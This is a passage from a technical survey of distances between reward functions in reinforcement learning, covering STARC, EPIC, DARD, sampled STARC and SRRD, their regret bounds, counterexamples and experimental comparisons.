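2. Standardising a reward doesn't change its ranking of policies, so π2 still has at least as high a return as π1 under the standardised R2. The first and third brackets are each at most K · d and the second is at most zero, which makes the loss under the standardised R1 at most 2K · d.
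3. To get back to the original R1, multiply by the length that the second step divided by. The range of returns is itself a norm on canonicalised rewards, so this length is at most another constant, K′, times the range of R1. This gives U = 2KK′.

The lower bound uses the angle.

1. After the second step, all non-constant rewards lie on the surface of a convex body around the origin. Two points on such a surface can't be far apart and yet lie in almost the same direction, so the angle between them is at least some constant times d.
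2. Projecting the two rewards onto the directions of the occupancy measures may shrink the angle, but only by a limited factor, because the projection never maps two different canonicalised rewards to the same point. Call the resulting angle θ.
3. The set of occupancy measures contains a small ball, with diameter ε. If θ is at most 90°, take two policies at opposite ends of the ball, on a line along which J2 is constant. One of the two directions along the line lowers J1 by ε · sin θ times the length of the projected R1, and sin θ is at least 2θ/π. If θ is larger than 90°, walking straight against the arrow of R1 raises J2 and loses even more.
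4. The length of the projected R1 is at least a constant times the range of R1. Multiplying all the constants gives L.

If R2 is constant, there is no angle to measure, but every move is then permitted and the loss is the whole range.

### Uniqueness up to constants

Suppose two distances, d and d′, are both sound and complete. The lower bound for d and the upper bound for d′ give L · d ≤ W ≤ U′ · d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. Swapping d and d′ gives the reverse bound. Any two such distances therefore agree up to constant factors, and each is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially answered how to measure the distance between rewards correctly, and that we should not expect much improvement on STARC distances.

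This goes too far. The constants depend on the environment, and they can be very bad. Suppose a machine handles routine cases 99% of the time and emergencies 1% of the time. In each case it takes either the right action or the wrong one, and then the process ends. The wrong action always has a reward of 0. The table gives three situations, with the L2 distance from before:

| True reward for the right action | Mistake in the learned reward | L2 distance | W |
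|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both cases | exchanges right and wrong in emergencies | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 1 in both cases | exchanges right and wrong in routine cases | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.01 in routine cases, 1 in emergencies | exchanges right and wrong in routine cases | 0.02 | 0.995 |

The first two learned rewards are equally far from the true one, although the first is nearly harmless and the second is as bad as possible. The third has a tiny distance but loses almost everything. A routine mistake loses little return, but routine cases are so common that they make up half of the total return. In this environment U is at least about 50 and L at most about 0.014, so a distance of 0.02 barely constrains W. If emergencies are rarer, the constants are even farther apart.

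This happens because the L2 norm doesn't account for how often the agent meets each case, which has a large effect on returns. Weighted norms are also allowed, and multiplying each entry by the frequency of its case before measuring lengths changes the three distances to 0.02, 2.00 and 1.41, which are far closer to W. In longer tasks the frequencies depend on the policy, so it is less clear which weights to use.

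The choice of canonicalisation can also make a large difference. In the flat, consider again the learned reward that pays for every move and the one that pays for staying in either room. Optimising either one loses the full return of 9, so W is 1 for both. Their L2 distances from the true reward are:

| Canonicalisation | Pays for every move | Pays for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Value-adjusted, π always stays | 1.45 | 1.38 |
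| Value-adjusted, π chooses at random | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Minimal L2 | 1.78 | 0.92 |

An engineer comparing two learned rewards should therefore use the same version of STARC for both. Distances from different papers can be compared only if every choice that defines the version matches.

One version has constants that don't depend on the environment. Since the range of returns is a norm on canonicalised rewards, it can serve in both the second and the third step. The distance between R1 and R2 is then the range of

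R1/(range of R1) − R2/(range of R2).

This distance is the range of the difference described in the previous section, after both rewards are scaled to a range of 1. It needs no separate canonicalisation because shaping and redistribution do not change the range.

For this version, W is at most the distance itself. After scaling, the loss under R1 from any permitted move equals the change in J1 − J2 between the two policies plus the change in J2. The first part is at most the range of the difference, and the second is at most zero. W is also at least half the distance. To see this, take the pair of policies between which J1 − J2 changes most, and mix it with a pair that spans the full range of R1 or of R2, until the two resulting policies have the same return under R2. The loss that remains under R1 is at least half the distance. (If the pair that spans the range of R1 is itself a permitted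 move, W is 1 and there is nothing to prove, since the distance is never more than 2.)

In the one-step example, the distances are 0.02 for R2 and 1.98 for R3, while W is 0.0199 and 0.9999, respectively. In the three situations with the machine, the distances are 0.02, 1.98 and 0.995.

The drawback is that one has to solve six planning problems to find the best and the worst policy under each reward and then under the difference. Value-adjusted levelling with an L2 norm requires only the value of one fixed policy under each reward, which is much easier to estimate.

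### Assumptions and scope

All these theorems assume finitely many states and actions. The proofs use this assumption to bound one norm by a constant multiple of another, which is not possible in general with infinitely many dimensions. Skalse and colleagues apply a STARC distance to a simulated robot arm with continuous states, using sampled steps, but the guarantees don't cover that case, and they leave the extension to continuous environments for future work. The machine example suggests that this extension won't be easy with unweighted norms, because L shrinks along with the probability of the rarest case, and a continuous environment has arbitrarily rare cases.

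STARC distances also depend on the transition function, because next-state redistribution does. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a meaningful limitation. They argue that value-adjusted levelling only requires sampling from the environment, which any reinforcement learner can do. They add that if the agent will be deployed in a different environment from the one it learned in, the engineer can use the new environment's transition function. This is reasonable if the engineer can sample from the new environment before deployment.

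If the environment changes, a small distance between two rewards in the old environment doesn't guarantee a small distance in the new one, as in the slippery hall example. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards at distance 0 in the old environment can be as far apart as possible in the new one, and that changing the discount factor can have the same effect. Skalse and colleagues mention that one can define similar distances that ignore the transition function, but with weaker guarantees.

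They also concede that their notion of regret is fairly strong, and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. W considers every pair of policies, including pairs where no training run would lead from one to the other. For R3, the worst move is from a policy that is nearly optimal under both rewards to one that is useless under R1, with no gain under R3. An engineer who is confident that training will find the exact optimum could use R3 safely, but completeness guarantees that every STARC distance between R1 and R3 will be large.

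However, we can't weaken the notion as far as the regret of the optimised policy. As in the previous section, we can change R1 gradually into (0, 0, 1) so that the best action switches only at a near tie and the total regret is arbitrarily small. If a pseudometric were complete for that regret, the triangle inequality would make the distance between R1 and (0, 0, 1) zero, so it couldn't also be sound. With three or more actions, then, no pseudometric can bound the regret of the optimised policy from both sides. A distance more permissive than STARC must lack one of the two bounds or count at least some moves between policies that aren't optimal.

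## Estimating distances without training a policy

Computing a STARC distance exactly requires going through every state and action, which an engineer can't do in a large environment. The engineer can instead sample some steps, find the reward that each function gives for them, and estimate a distance from these rewards. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this purpose in 2020, and believed it was the first method to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy.

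### EPIC

EPIC first removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how well the results correlate. To remove the shaping, the engineer chooses a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both drawn at random from these distributions, independently of each other. The canonical reward is

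C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γE[m(S)],

where S is a random state. The two middle terms are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant. If someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, then m(s) is lower by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so the new shaping cancels the old.

In the flat, suppose both distributions are uniform and the true reward is 0 for impossible steps, such as choosing to stay in the hall but ending up in the kitchen. The average m is then 0 in the hall and 0.25 in the kitchen. The shaped version has a potential of 10 in the hall.

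| Step | True reward | Shaped version | Canonical reward of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | −1 | −0.1125 |
| Move to the kitchen | 0 | −10 | 0.1125 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0.8625 |
| Move to the hall | 0 | 9 | −0.3625 |

In the second stage, the engineer draws steps from a coverage distribution, which determines the steps on which the two rewards are compared. With ρ as the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards on these steps, the distance is

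D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Correlation ignores scale, so R and 100R are at distance 0. EPIC is a pseudometric. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the coverage distribution is the one used to compute m, EPIC equals half the L2 distance between the canonical rewards after each is divided by its L2 norm. This norm weights each step by its probability under the coverage distribution.

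The engineer draws one batch of steps and a second batch of state-action pairs, then uses the second batch to estimate the averages for every step in the first. This requires no planning or training.

Because EPIC draws next states without regard to the transition function, it needs rewards for steps that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, since such steps may become possible where the agent is deployed. But the data used to learn a reward doesn't include these steps, so the learned values for them may be arbitrary. Suppose a learned reward for the flat is correct on all four possible steps but gives 10 for the impossible step of staying in the hall and ending up in the kitchen. This error doesn't change any policy's return, but with uniform distributions the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.70, almost the same as for an unrelated reward. Restricting the coverage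 distribution to possible steps doesn't help (the distance is then 0.73), because the impossible step still affects m.

Broad distributions limit this effect. Gleave and colleagues show that changing the reward for a single step (x, u, x′) by λ changes the added shaping by at most λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′), where P is the probability of drawing that state or action. With uniform distributions, this bound is 0.36λ in the flat and about 0.001λ with a hundred states and ten actions, although a learned reward can be wrong on many impossible steps at once.

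### The regret bound and a counterexample

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the optimised policy. If π1 is optimal for R1 and π2 for R2, then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16K‖R1‖D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R1‖ is the L2 length of the reward. The constant K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the steps the two policies take. At every time t, the probability that π1 or π2 makes a given step must be at most K times the probability of that step under the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy is certain to make some step at some time, and the coverage distribution gives that step a probability of 0.001, then K is at least 1,000.

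A uniform coverage distribution always satisfies the condition with K = |S|²|A|. For 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, K is 4,096, and the bound on the regret is about 1.3 million times the product of the length of R1 and the distance. This bound is too large to be useful as a numerical guarantee, but the theorem does establish that the regret goes to zero with the distance if R1 stays fixed. This holds for any transition function, as long as the coverage distribution includes the steps the policies take under that function. A version for continuous environments also assumes that rewards change smoothly.

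Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to any pair of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1), but object to the factor ‖R1‖. An engineer wants to know what share of the achievable return is at risk, so the loss should be compared with the range of returns. The norm ‖R1‖ can be huge even when that range is tiny, because next-state redistribution can increase the norm without changing any policy's return.

The counterexample uses this gap by adding the same large redistribution to a reward and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders. EPIC doesn't remove the redistribution, so the distance between the two resulting rewards is close to zero. In the flat, suppose the true reward gives 1 for staying in the kitchen and the learned reward gives −1, and both give 100 for the same impossible step as before. An agent that optimises the learned reward never stays in the kitchen and loses the whole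 return of 9. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is only 0.013, and it drops to 0.0013 if we replace 100 with 1,000. EPIC is therefore not sound in the sense of the previous section. The regret bound still holds, because at a distance of 0.013 it allows a loss of about 1,700.

EPIC isn't complete either. The two rewards from earlier, which swap 1 and 0.1 between two next states, rank policies identically in every environment, but their EPIC distance is positive. Gleave and colleagues knew that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and pointed out that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments, since actions have no effect in some of them.

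The counterexample's practical importance depends on whether learned rewards contain large errors that cancel in this way. It requires both rewards to contain the same large redistribution, which is unlikely if a person wrote one and a network learned the other, but two networks trained on the same data might well share such errors.

### The experiments of 2020

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler distances, which they devised as baselines:

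- Episode return correlation (ERC) computes the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. Shaping changes the return of an episode by an amount that depends on its starting state, so if starting states vary, shaping can push this distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1.
- Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) searches all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the one closest to the other reward. It then divides the result by the same distance for a reward of zero. The search uses gradient descent, which may stop early, and the measure isn't symmetric.

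The first test used hand-written rewards for a point that accelerates left or right along a line and should reach the middle. Some pairs were equivalent, so their true distance was 0. EPIC estimated it as less than 0.001, but for one such pair NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. The NPEC comparisons took 31 hours. Those for EPIC and ERC each took less than two hours, and a rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

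In the second test, a point had to get around a wall to a goal, and four methods learned a reward from synthetic data based on the true reward. The first fitted reward labels directly and the second learned from comparisons between trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together. The researchers also wrote a reward called Mirage, which is correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. They computed EPIC with three coverage distributions, using the steps of a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both. They then trained new policies on each reward nine times and measured the true return in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

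| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
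| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a smaller distance corresponded to a better return in both mazes, and the rewards ranked in the same order under all three coverage distributions. ERC and NPEC depended much more on the coverage distribution. Under NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons when the steps came from the random policy, but only twice as far when they came from the expert.

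The returns also show why judging a reward by a policy's behavior can be misleading. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. In the changed maze, policies trained on the comparison reward beat those trained on the true reward. This must be an effect of the training, since no policy can earn a higher true return than one that is optimal for the true reward.

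A distance estimated from samples can miss errors in places the samples rarely reach, as the Mirage reward shows. The random policy rarely visits the spot where Mirage is misleading, and the expert almost never does. With samples from either policy, EPIC therefore rates Mirage as better than any learned reward, although it leads to one of the worst policies. A mixture of the two policies reveals the problem, because the expert gets around the wall and the random policy then wanders off. But the designers of Mirage knew where the misleading spot was, and an engineer without this knowledge can't tell whether a mixture visits the spots that matter. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, and concede that any test that treats the reward as a black box is informative only about the steps it visits.

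### DARD

In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses the transition function to reduce EPIC's reliance on impossible steps. In Skalse and colleagues' notation, its canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping cancels out as in EPIC, but the first two expectations now cover only steps that can happen. The second stage is again a Pearson distance.

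The last expectation can still include impossible steps, because S″ follows s′ and need not be able to follow S′. For example, when the robot moves from the hall to the kitchen, S′ can be the hall and S″ the kitchen, with "stay" as the action. This is the impossible step from the EPIC examples. Skalse and colleagues give a second example, an environment with three states that always follow one another in a cycle, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are 0 on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. All policies have the same return under both, but their DARD distance is positive. (Drawing the coverage steps from the real transitions would remove the problem in this environment, though not in the flat.)

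They raise other objections as well:

- The last expectation depends on both s and s′ in a way that potential shaping cannot, so the canonical reward may rank policies differently from the original.
- It is unclear whether two rewards get the same canonical form only if they differ by shaping.
- Applying the formula twice can give a different result from applying it once.
- The original paper proves no regret bound.

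Skalse and colleagues note that the lack of a proof doesn't mean that no bound exists, but the counterexample to EPIC also rules out a bound for DARD in terms of the range of returns. DARD's canonical reward is linear in R and doesn't remove next-state redistribution. If we add the same large redistribution to a reward and to its negative, the correlation between the canonical rewards approaches 1 and the distance approaches 0, while the loss is still the full range of returns.

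### Sampled STARC

Value-adjusted levelling, the STARC canonicalisation that uses the value function of a fixed policy, also works with samples. Skalse and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Pick any policy π, such as one that chooses actions at random, and keep it fixed.
2. For each reward, train a neural network to estimate V^π, the value of each state under π.
3. For each sampled state and action, draw next states from the environment and average R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′).
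4. Estimate the lengths of the two canonical rewards and the distance between them from averages over the sampled steps. The number of possible steps cancels out, so one doesn't need to know it, and the same estimate works in continuous environments.

EPIC is more similar to sampled STARC than the formulas suggest. Its canonical reward is exactly R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value function of a random policy in an imaginary environment where every action leads to a random state. Sampled STARC instead computes V in the real environment and averages over the real next states, so impossible steps do not affect the distance. In the two examples from the flat, any exact STARC distance based on value-adjusted levelling is 0 for the reward that is wrong only on the impossible step. With the L2 norm, the distance between the reward and its negative is 2, the largest possible value.

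The disadvantage is the second step, which EPIC and DARD don't need. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that estimating a value function is iterative and can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The objection holds in small environments, where the two calculations are similar. With sampling, however, evaluating a fixed policy is usually much easier than finding the best one, because it doesn't require a search for better actions and the same recorded behaviour can be used for every reward. The third step may be the larger obstacle. A fixed data set often contains only one next state for each state and action, so unless the environment is deterministic, the engineer needs access to the environment or a model of it.

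### How well each distance tracks regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances in small random environments, where they could compute the best and worst policies directly. Each environment had 32 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95, and each action in a given state could lead to about five states. They generated the rewards at random and sometimes made them sparse, rescaled, shifted or shaped them.

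Two random rewards are almost always unrelated, so a test on such pairs alone could not assess small distances. The researchers moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. With 192 environments and 16 starting pairs in each, this gave 49,152 comparisons. For each, they computed the regret of the optimised policy in both directions, divided each regret by the range of returns and averaged the results.

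The table shows how this regret correlates with several of the distances. Each column uses the same norm for dividing by length and for measuring the distance. The weighted norms multiply each step by its transition probability, so impossible steps have no effect.

| Canonicalisation | L2 | L1 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
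| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Value-adjusted, without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

In the L2 column, which contains the original versions of EPIC and DARD, STARC has a correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. With the L1 norm, STARC's correlation rises to 0.873. Value-adjusted levelling did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms tested.

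However, the L2 column is somewhat unfair to EPIC because it gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, and about five in six of these are practically impossible in the test environments. Gleave and colleagues advise against this, and in their grid example they took the next state from the environment's rules. The weighted L2 norm is closer to their advice, and it cuts STARC's lead over EPIC from 0.078 to 0.033. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a distance that isn't a STARC distance. It omits the averaging over next states, divides by the L1 norm and compares the results with the weighted L1 norm. For predicting regret in these environments, ignoring impossible steps seems to matter about as much as removing redistribution exactly.

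STARC is hard to use badly. With value-adjusted levelling, every combination that included division by length had a correlation between 0.707 and 0.873. With EPIC's canonicalisation, an unlucky choice of norms lowered the correlation to 0.052. Both need division by length, since no canonicalised distance without it had a correlation above 0.184.

The STARC theorems concern worst-case ranking regret, while the experiment behind these correlations considers only optimal policies. As we saw in the previous section, no pseudometric can bound the regret of the optimised policy from both sides, so some scatter is unavoidable. The gradual steps between rewards probably also raise the correlation for all reasonable distances, because distance and regret both tend to grow along the way. The correlations are more useful for comparing distances with one another than for predicting how well any of them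 will do on a real task.

### A true distance of zero, estimated at 0.9

Skalse and colleagues also tried sampled STARC on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves its fingertip to a target. It has an 11-dimensional continuous state and a 2-dimensional continuous action. They used value-adjusted levelling with a random policy and the L2 norm, and compared the true reward with four others:

| Reward | Expected relation to the true reward | Estimated distance |
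|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | equivalent, distance 0 | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | similar | 1.26 |
| Random | unrelated, distance about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | opposite, distance 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are far off. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because they add up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This can't fully explain the errors, because the estimate for the negative reward is too small. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors. It weakens any correlation between them, positive or negative, which pulls all estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. An estimate of 0.90 for equivalent rewards corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 instead of 1.

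They don't consider the error a problem for ranking rewards, which is reasonable as long as the noise is about equally strong for each reward. But a ranking doesn't tell an engineer whether a single learned reward is safe. An estimate of 0.9 could mean that the reward is bad, or that it is perfect but the value estimates are noisy. To tell these apart, one can shape the true reward at random, as in the first row, and measure the distance between the shaped reward and the original. If this baseline is far above zero, the value estimates need more data.

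### Sparse samples

Missing steps affect EPIC, although noise in value functions doesn't. Nyanhongo and colleagues study the case where an engineer knows the rewards only for the steps in a data set. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring cells produces fewer than 400 of them, however long it explores.

EPIC needs the average reward from each state to all sampled states. Its standard estimate adds up the available rewards and divides by the full number of states, so any step missing from the sample counts as a reward of zero. In an example with eight states and one action, Nyanhongo and colleagues gave every step a reward of 1 and then added random shaping a thousand times. The canonical reward of a given step should be the same each time. It was the same when the sample included every step, but its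 standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), relies as far as possible on steps that follow one another in the data. It uses six sets of states:

- S1 contains the states that follow s′, and S5 those that follow S1.
- S2 contains the states that follow s, except final ones, and S6 those that follow S2.
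- S3 contains all states from which any sampled step starts, and S4 those that follow S3.

The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S1) − R(s, A, S2) − γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) − γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) − γ²R(S4, A, S5)].

The first three expectations resemble those in EPIC and DARD. Alone, they would leave terms for the potentials of S1, S2, S3 and S4, which the remaining four expectations cancel. In all but the last two expectations, the second set of states follows from the first, so the data should contain many of the required steps. The last two use steps between states that may not be connected, but some of these steps are certain to be available because S4 includes S1 and S3 includes S2. The final stage computes the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

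Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the regret goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. They also bound the shaping that remains when steps are missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. With M as the largest potential and Z as the largest unshaped reward, the bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof assumes that hardly any of the steps that follow naturally in the data are missing. SRRD's bound is half of DARD's, but this appears to be only because the largest possible canonical reward grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while DARD has four.

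The experiments are better evidence. In the first, the researchers compared a reward with a shaped copy of it, whose true distance is 0, in a 20 × 20 grid and in a task where a ball avoids moving obstacles. They sampled between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy in each environment and averaged the results over 200 trials. SRRD's estimate approached zero at lower coverage than DARD's, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When the agent could only move to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10%, and EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

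In the second experiment, a classifier had to identify which of several agents a reward function came from. It found the closest known rewards and chose the agent that appeared most often among them. The experiment covered seven domains, including the video game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each.

| Domain and kind of reward | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
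|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, hand-written with random shaping | 69.8% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| Drone combat, learned by preferential-trajectory IRL | 52.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% | 78.3% |
| StarCraft II, learned by AIRL | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Hospital records, learned by AIRL | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations. Its lead over EPIC was statistically significant in 22 combinations and its lead over DARD in 24, though these leads were often only a few percentage points. They were usually clearest for hand-written rewards, to which the researchers had added the kind of shaping that SRRD removes.

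These experiments test how well the distances identify agents. They don't measure regret, so they don't show how well the distances predict the return a policy will lose. The paper also leaves sampled STARC out of the comparison because it requires value functions. Like EPIC and DARD, SRRD doesn't remove next-state redistribution, so it can assign a large distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Its extra terms also require more computation. With 1,000 sampled steps and 1,000 state-action pairs, EPIC needs on the order of a million operations, while DARD and SRRD need on the order of a billion.

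### Comparing rankings of trajectories

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how two rewards, or a reward and a person, rank a set of recorded trajectories, without canonicalisation. If there are no ties, it equals the number of trajectory pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

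*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses this comparison because training policies is impractical in its setting. Computing the coefficient requires only the rewards along recorded trajectories, not a value function or rewards for impossible steps. It can also use a person's ranking when nobody can write down the true reward.

Rescaling a reward does not change the ranking. Shaping does not change it either if all trajectories start in the same state and either end in the same state or are long enough for discounting to make the end irrelevant. If the starting states differ, shaping can reorder the trajectories, and ERC has the same problem.

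Because the coefficient uses only the order, it ignores the size of a mistake. In the one-step example, each action is a trajectory. R1 ranks them a, b, c, while R2 ranks them b, a, c and R3 ranks them a, c, b. Both learned rewards get one pair out of three wrong, so both have a coefficient of 1/3. But R2 confuses two actions that are almost equally good, and R3 prefers a worthless action to a nearly perfect one. Their worst-case ranking regrets are 0.02 and almost 1. (The coefficient does recognise R4, the scaled copy, with a perfect 1.)

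Two rewards can have a perfect coefficient and still rank policies differently, because a policy's return is an average over trajectories. The reward (1, 0.01, 0) ranks the three actions exactly as R1 does. Under R1, always choosing b returns 0.99, while tossing a coin between a and c returns 0.5. Under the other reward, the coin toss still returns 0.5, but always choosing b returns only 0.01.

The choice of trajectories matters as much as the choice of steps does for EPIC. If no recorded trajectory goes near the spot where Mirage gives too much reward, each trajectory has the same return under Mirage as under the true reward, and the coefficient is 1.

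## Which distances bound which, and where they disagree

Even in the one-step example, greedy-action mismatch, the two return-based measures, and worst-case ranking regret disagree about the three learned rewards. The true reward in that example is R1 = (1, 0.99, 0).

| Learned reward | Greedy-action mismatch | Regret of the optimised policy | Largest return gap | Worst-case ranking regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
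| R2 = (0.99, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| R3 = (1, 0, 0.99) | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| R4 = (10, 9.9, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

R2 is farthest from R1 by greedy-action mismatch, which counts a mistake in full even if it loses only 0.01. R4 is farthest by the largest return gap, because its rewards are ten times as large. R3 is farthest by worst-case ranking regret, because it swaps a nearly perfect action with a worthless one.

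The result for R4 comes only from its units, and its return gap drops to 0 if we first divide each reward by its range. R2 and R3 already have a range of 1, so their gaps stay the same, and R3 is now farthest by return gap too. R3 is still closer to R1 than R2 is by mismatch and regret, which depend only on the best actions under the learned reward, while R2 is still closer by the two measures that cover all policies.

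### What each distance treats as identical

Two rewards can agree in four ways, listed from the strictest to the loosest:

1. Every policy has the same return under both, so the largest return gap is 0.
2. Both rank all policies the same way, so the worst-case ranking regret is 0, as is every STARC distance.
3. Both have the same optimal policies, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 0.
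4. Every policy that is optimal for the learned reward is also optimal for the true one, so the regret of the optimised policy is 0.

Each kind of agreement implies the next, but none of the steps can be reversed:

- Equal returns put all policies in the same order. R4 has the same order as R1 but different returns.
- The optimal policies are those at the top of the ranking, so equal rankings have equal optimal policies. R3 has the same optimal policy as R1 but a different ranking.
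- If the two sets of optimal policies are equal, a policy from one set is also in the other, so it loses nothing. But if the true reward is (1, 1, 0) and the learned one is (1, 0, 0), the agent takes a and loses nothing, although b is optimal only under the true reward.

Two rewards that rank policies identically also have the same optimal policies under the stricter definition, which requires greedy actions even in states that a policy never visits. If the rankings match for one starting distribution, they match for every starting distribution, so we can start the agent in any state and compare its best actions there. If neither reward has ties and every state has positive weight, the greedy-action mismatch is 0 exactly when the two rewards have the same optimal policies in this stricter sense.

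Occasionally the optimal policies determine the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate, who call such cases marginal, give the example of a single state with three actions, two of which tie for best. A policy's rank then depends only on how often it takes the third action.

Requiring the range of R1 − R2 to be 0, as it is for the flat's true and shaped rewards, is weaker than requiring equal returns but stronger than requiring equal rankings. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards have the same Boltzmann policy at any given β exactly when they meet this condition. The KL distance between Boltzmann policies is therefore stricter than any STARC distance.

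Skalse and Abate arrange the policies and rankings they study in a similar order, and note that such an order does not usually form a single line. EPIC, for example, does not fit in the list above. It is 0 for R1 and R4, which give different returns, but 0.70 for the flat's true reward and the version that differs only on an impossible step, which give every policy the same return.

### When one small distance guarantees another

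The previous comparison covers only distances of exactly 0. An engineer will usually measure a small positive distance and want to know which other distances must also be small.

For mismatch and regret, the answer depends on how much each wrong action costs. Let M be the share of its discounted steps in which the optimised policy takes an action that isn't greedy under R1. If every non-greedy action has a shortfall of at least g and at most G, the shortfall formula for regret gives

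gM/(1 − γ) ≤ regret ≤ GM/(1 − γ).

In the flat, g is 0.9 (waiting in the hall) and G is 1.9 (leaving the kitchen), so the regret is between 9M and 19M. If the regret is 0.09, the robot therefore chooses wrongly in at most 1% of its discounted steps. For a one-step choice, where γ is 0, R1 has g = 0.01 and G = 1, so with a mismatch of 1, the regret can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

If the engineer weights states differently, K is the largest value, across all states, of the optimised policy's share of visits to a state divided by that state's weight. With equal weights, K is at most the number of states. K is infinite if the policy visits a state with zero weight.

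Ranking regret is also at most twice the largest return gap, because Skalse and colleagues prove the factor-of-two bound for any change of policy that doesn't lower the return under R2.

In the table, D is the largest return gap, W is the worst-case ranking regret and "range" is the range of R1.

| Small distance | Other distance | Guarantee | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest return gap | Regret | at most 2D | none |
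| Largest return gap | Ranking regret | at most 2D/range | 0.001 × R1 and its negative: gap 0.002, W = 1 |
| Largest return gap | Mismatch | at most 2D(1 − γ)/g | R2: gap 0.01, mismatch 1 |
| Ranking regret | Regret | at most W × range | none, if regret is a share of the range |
| Ranking regret | Mismatch | at most W × range × (1 − γ)/g | R2: W = 0.0199, mismatch 1 |
| Ranking regret | Largest return gap | none | R4: W = 0, gap 9 |
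| Mismatch | Regret | at most KGM/(1 − γ) | the flat, reward for staying, weights from the kitchen policy's long-run visits: mismatch 0, regret 9 |
| Mismatch | Ranking regret | none | R3: mismatch 0, W = 0.9999 |
| Mismatch | Largest return gap | none | R4: mismatch 0, gap 9 |
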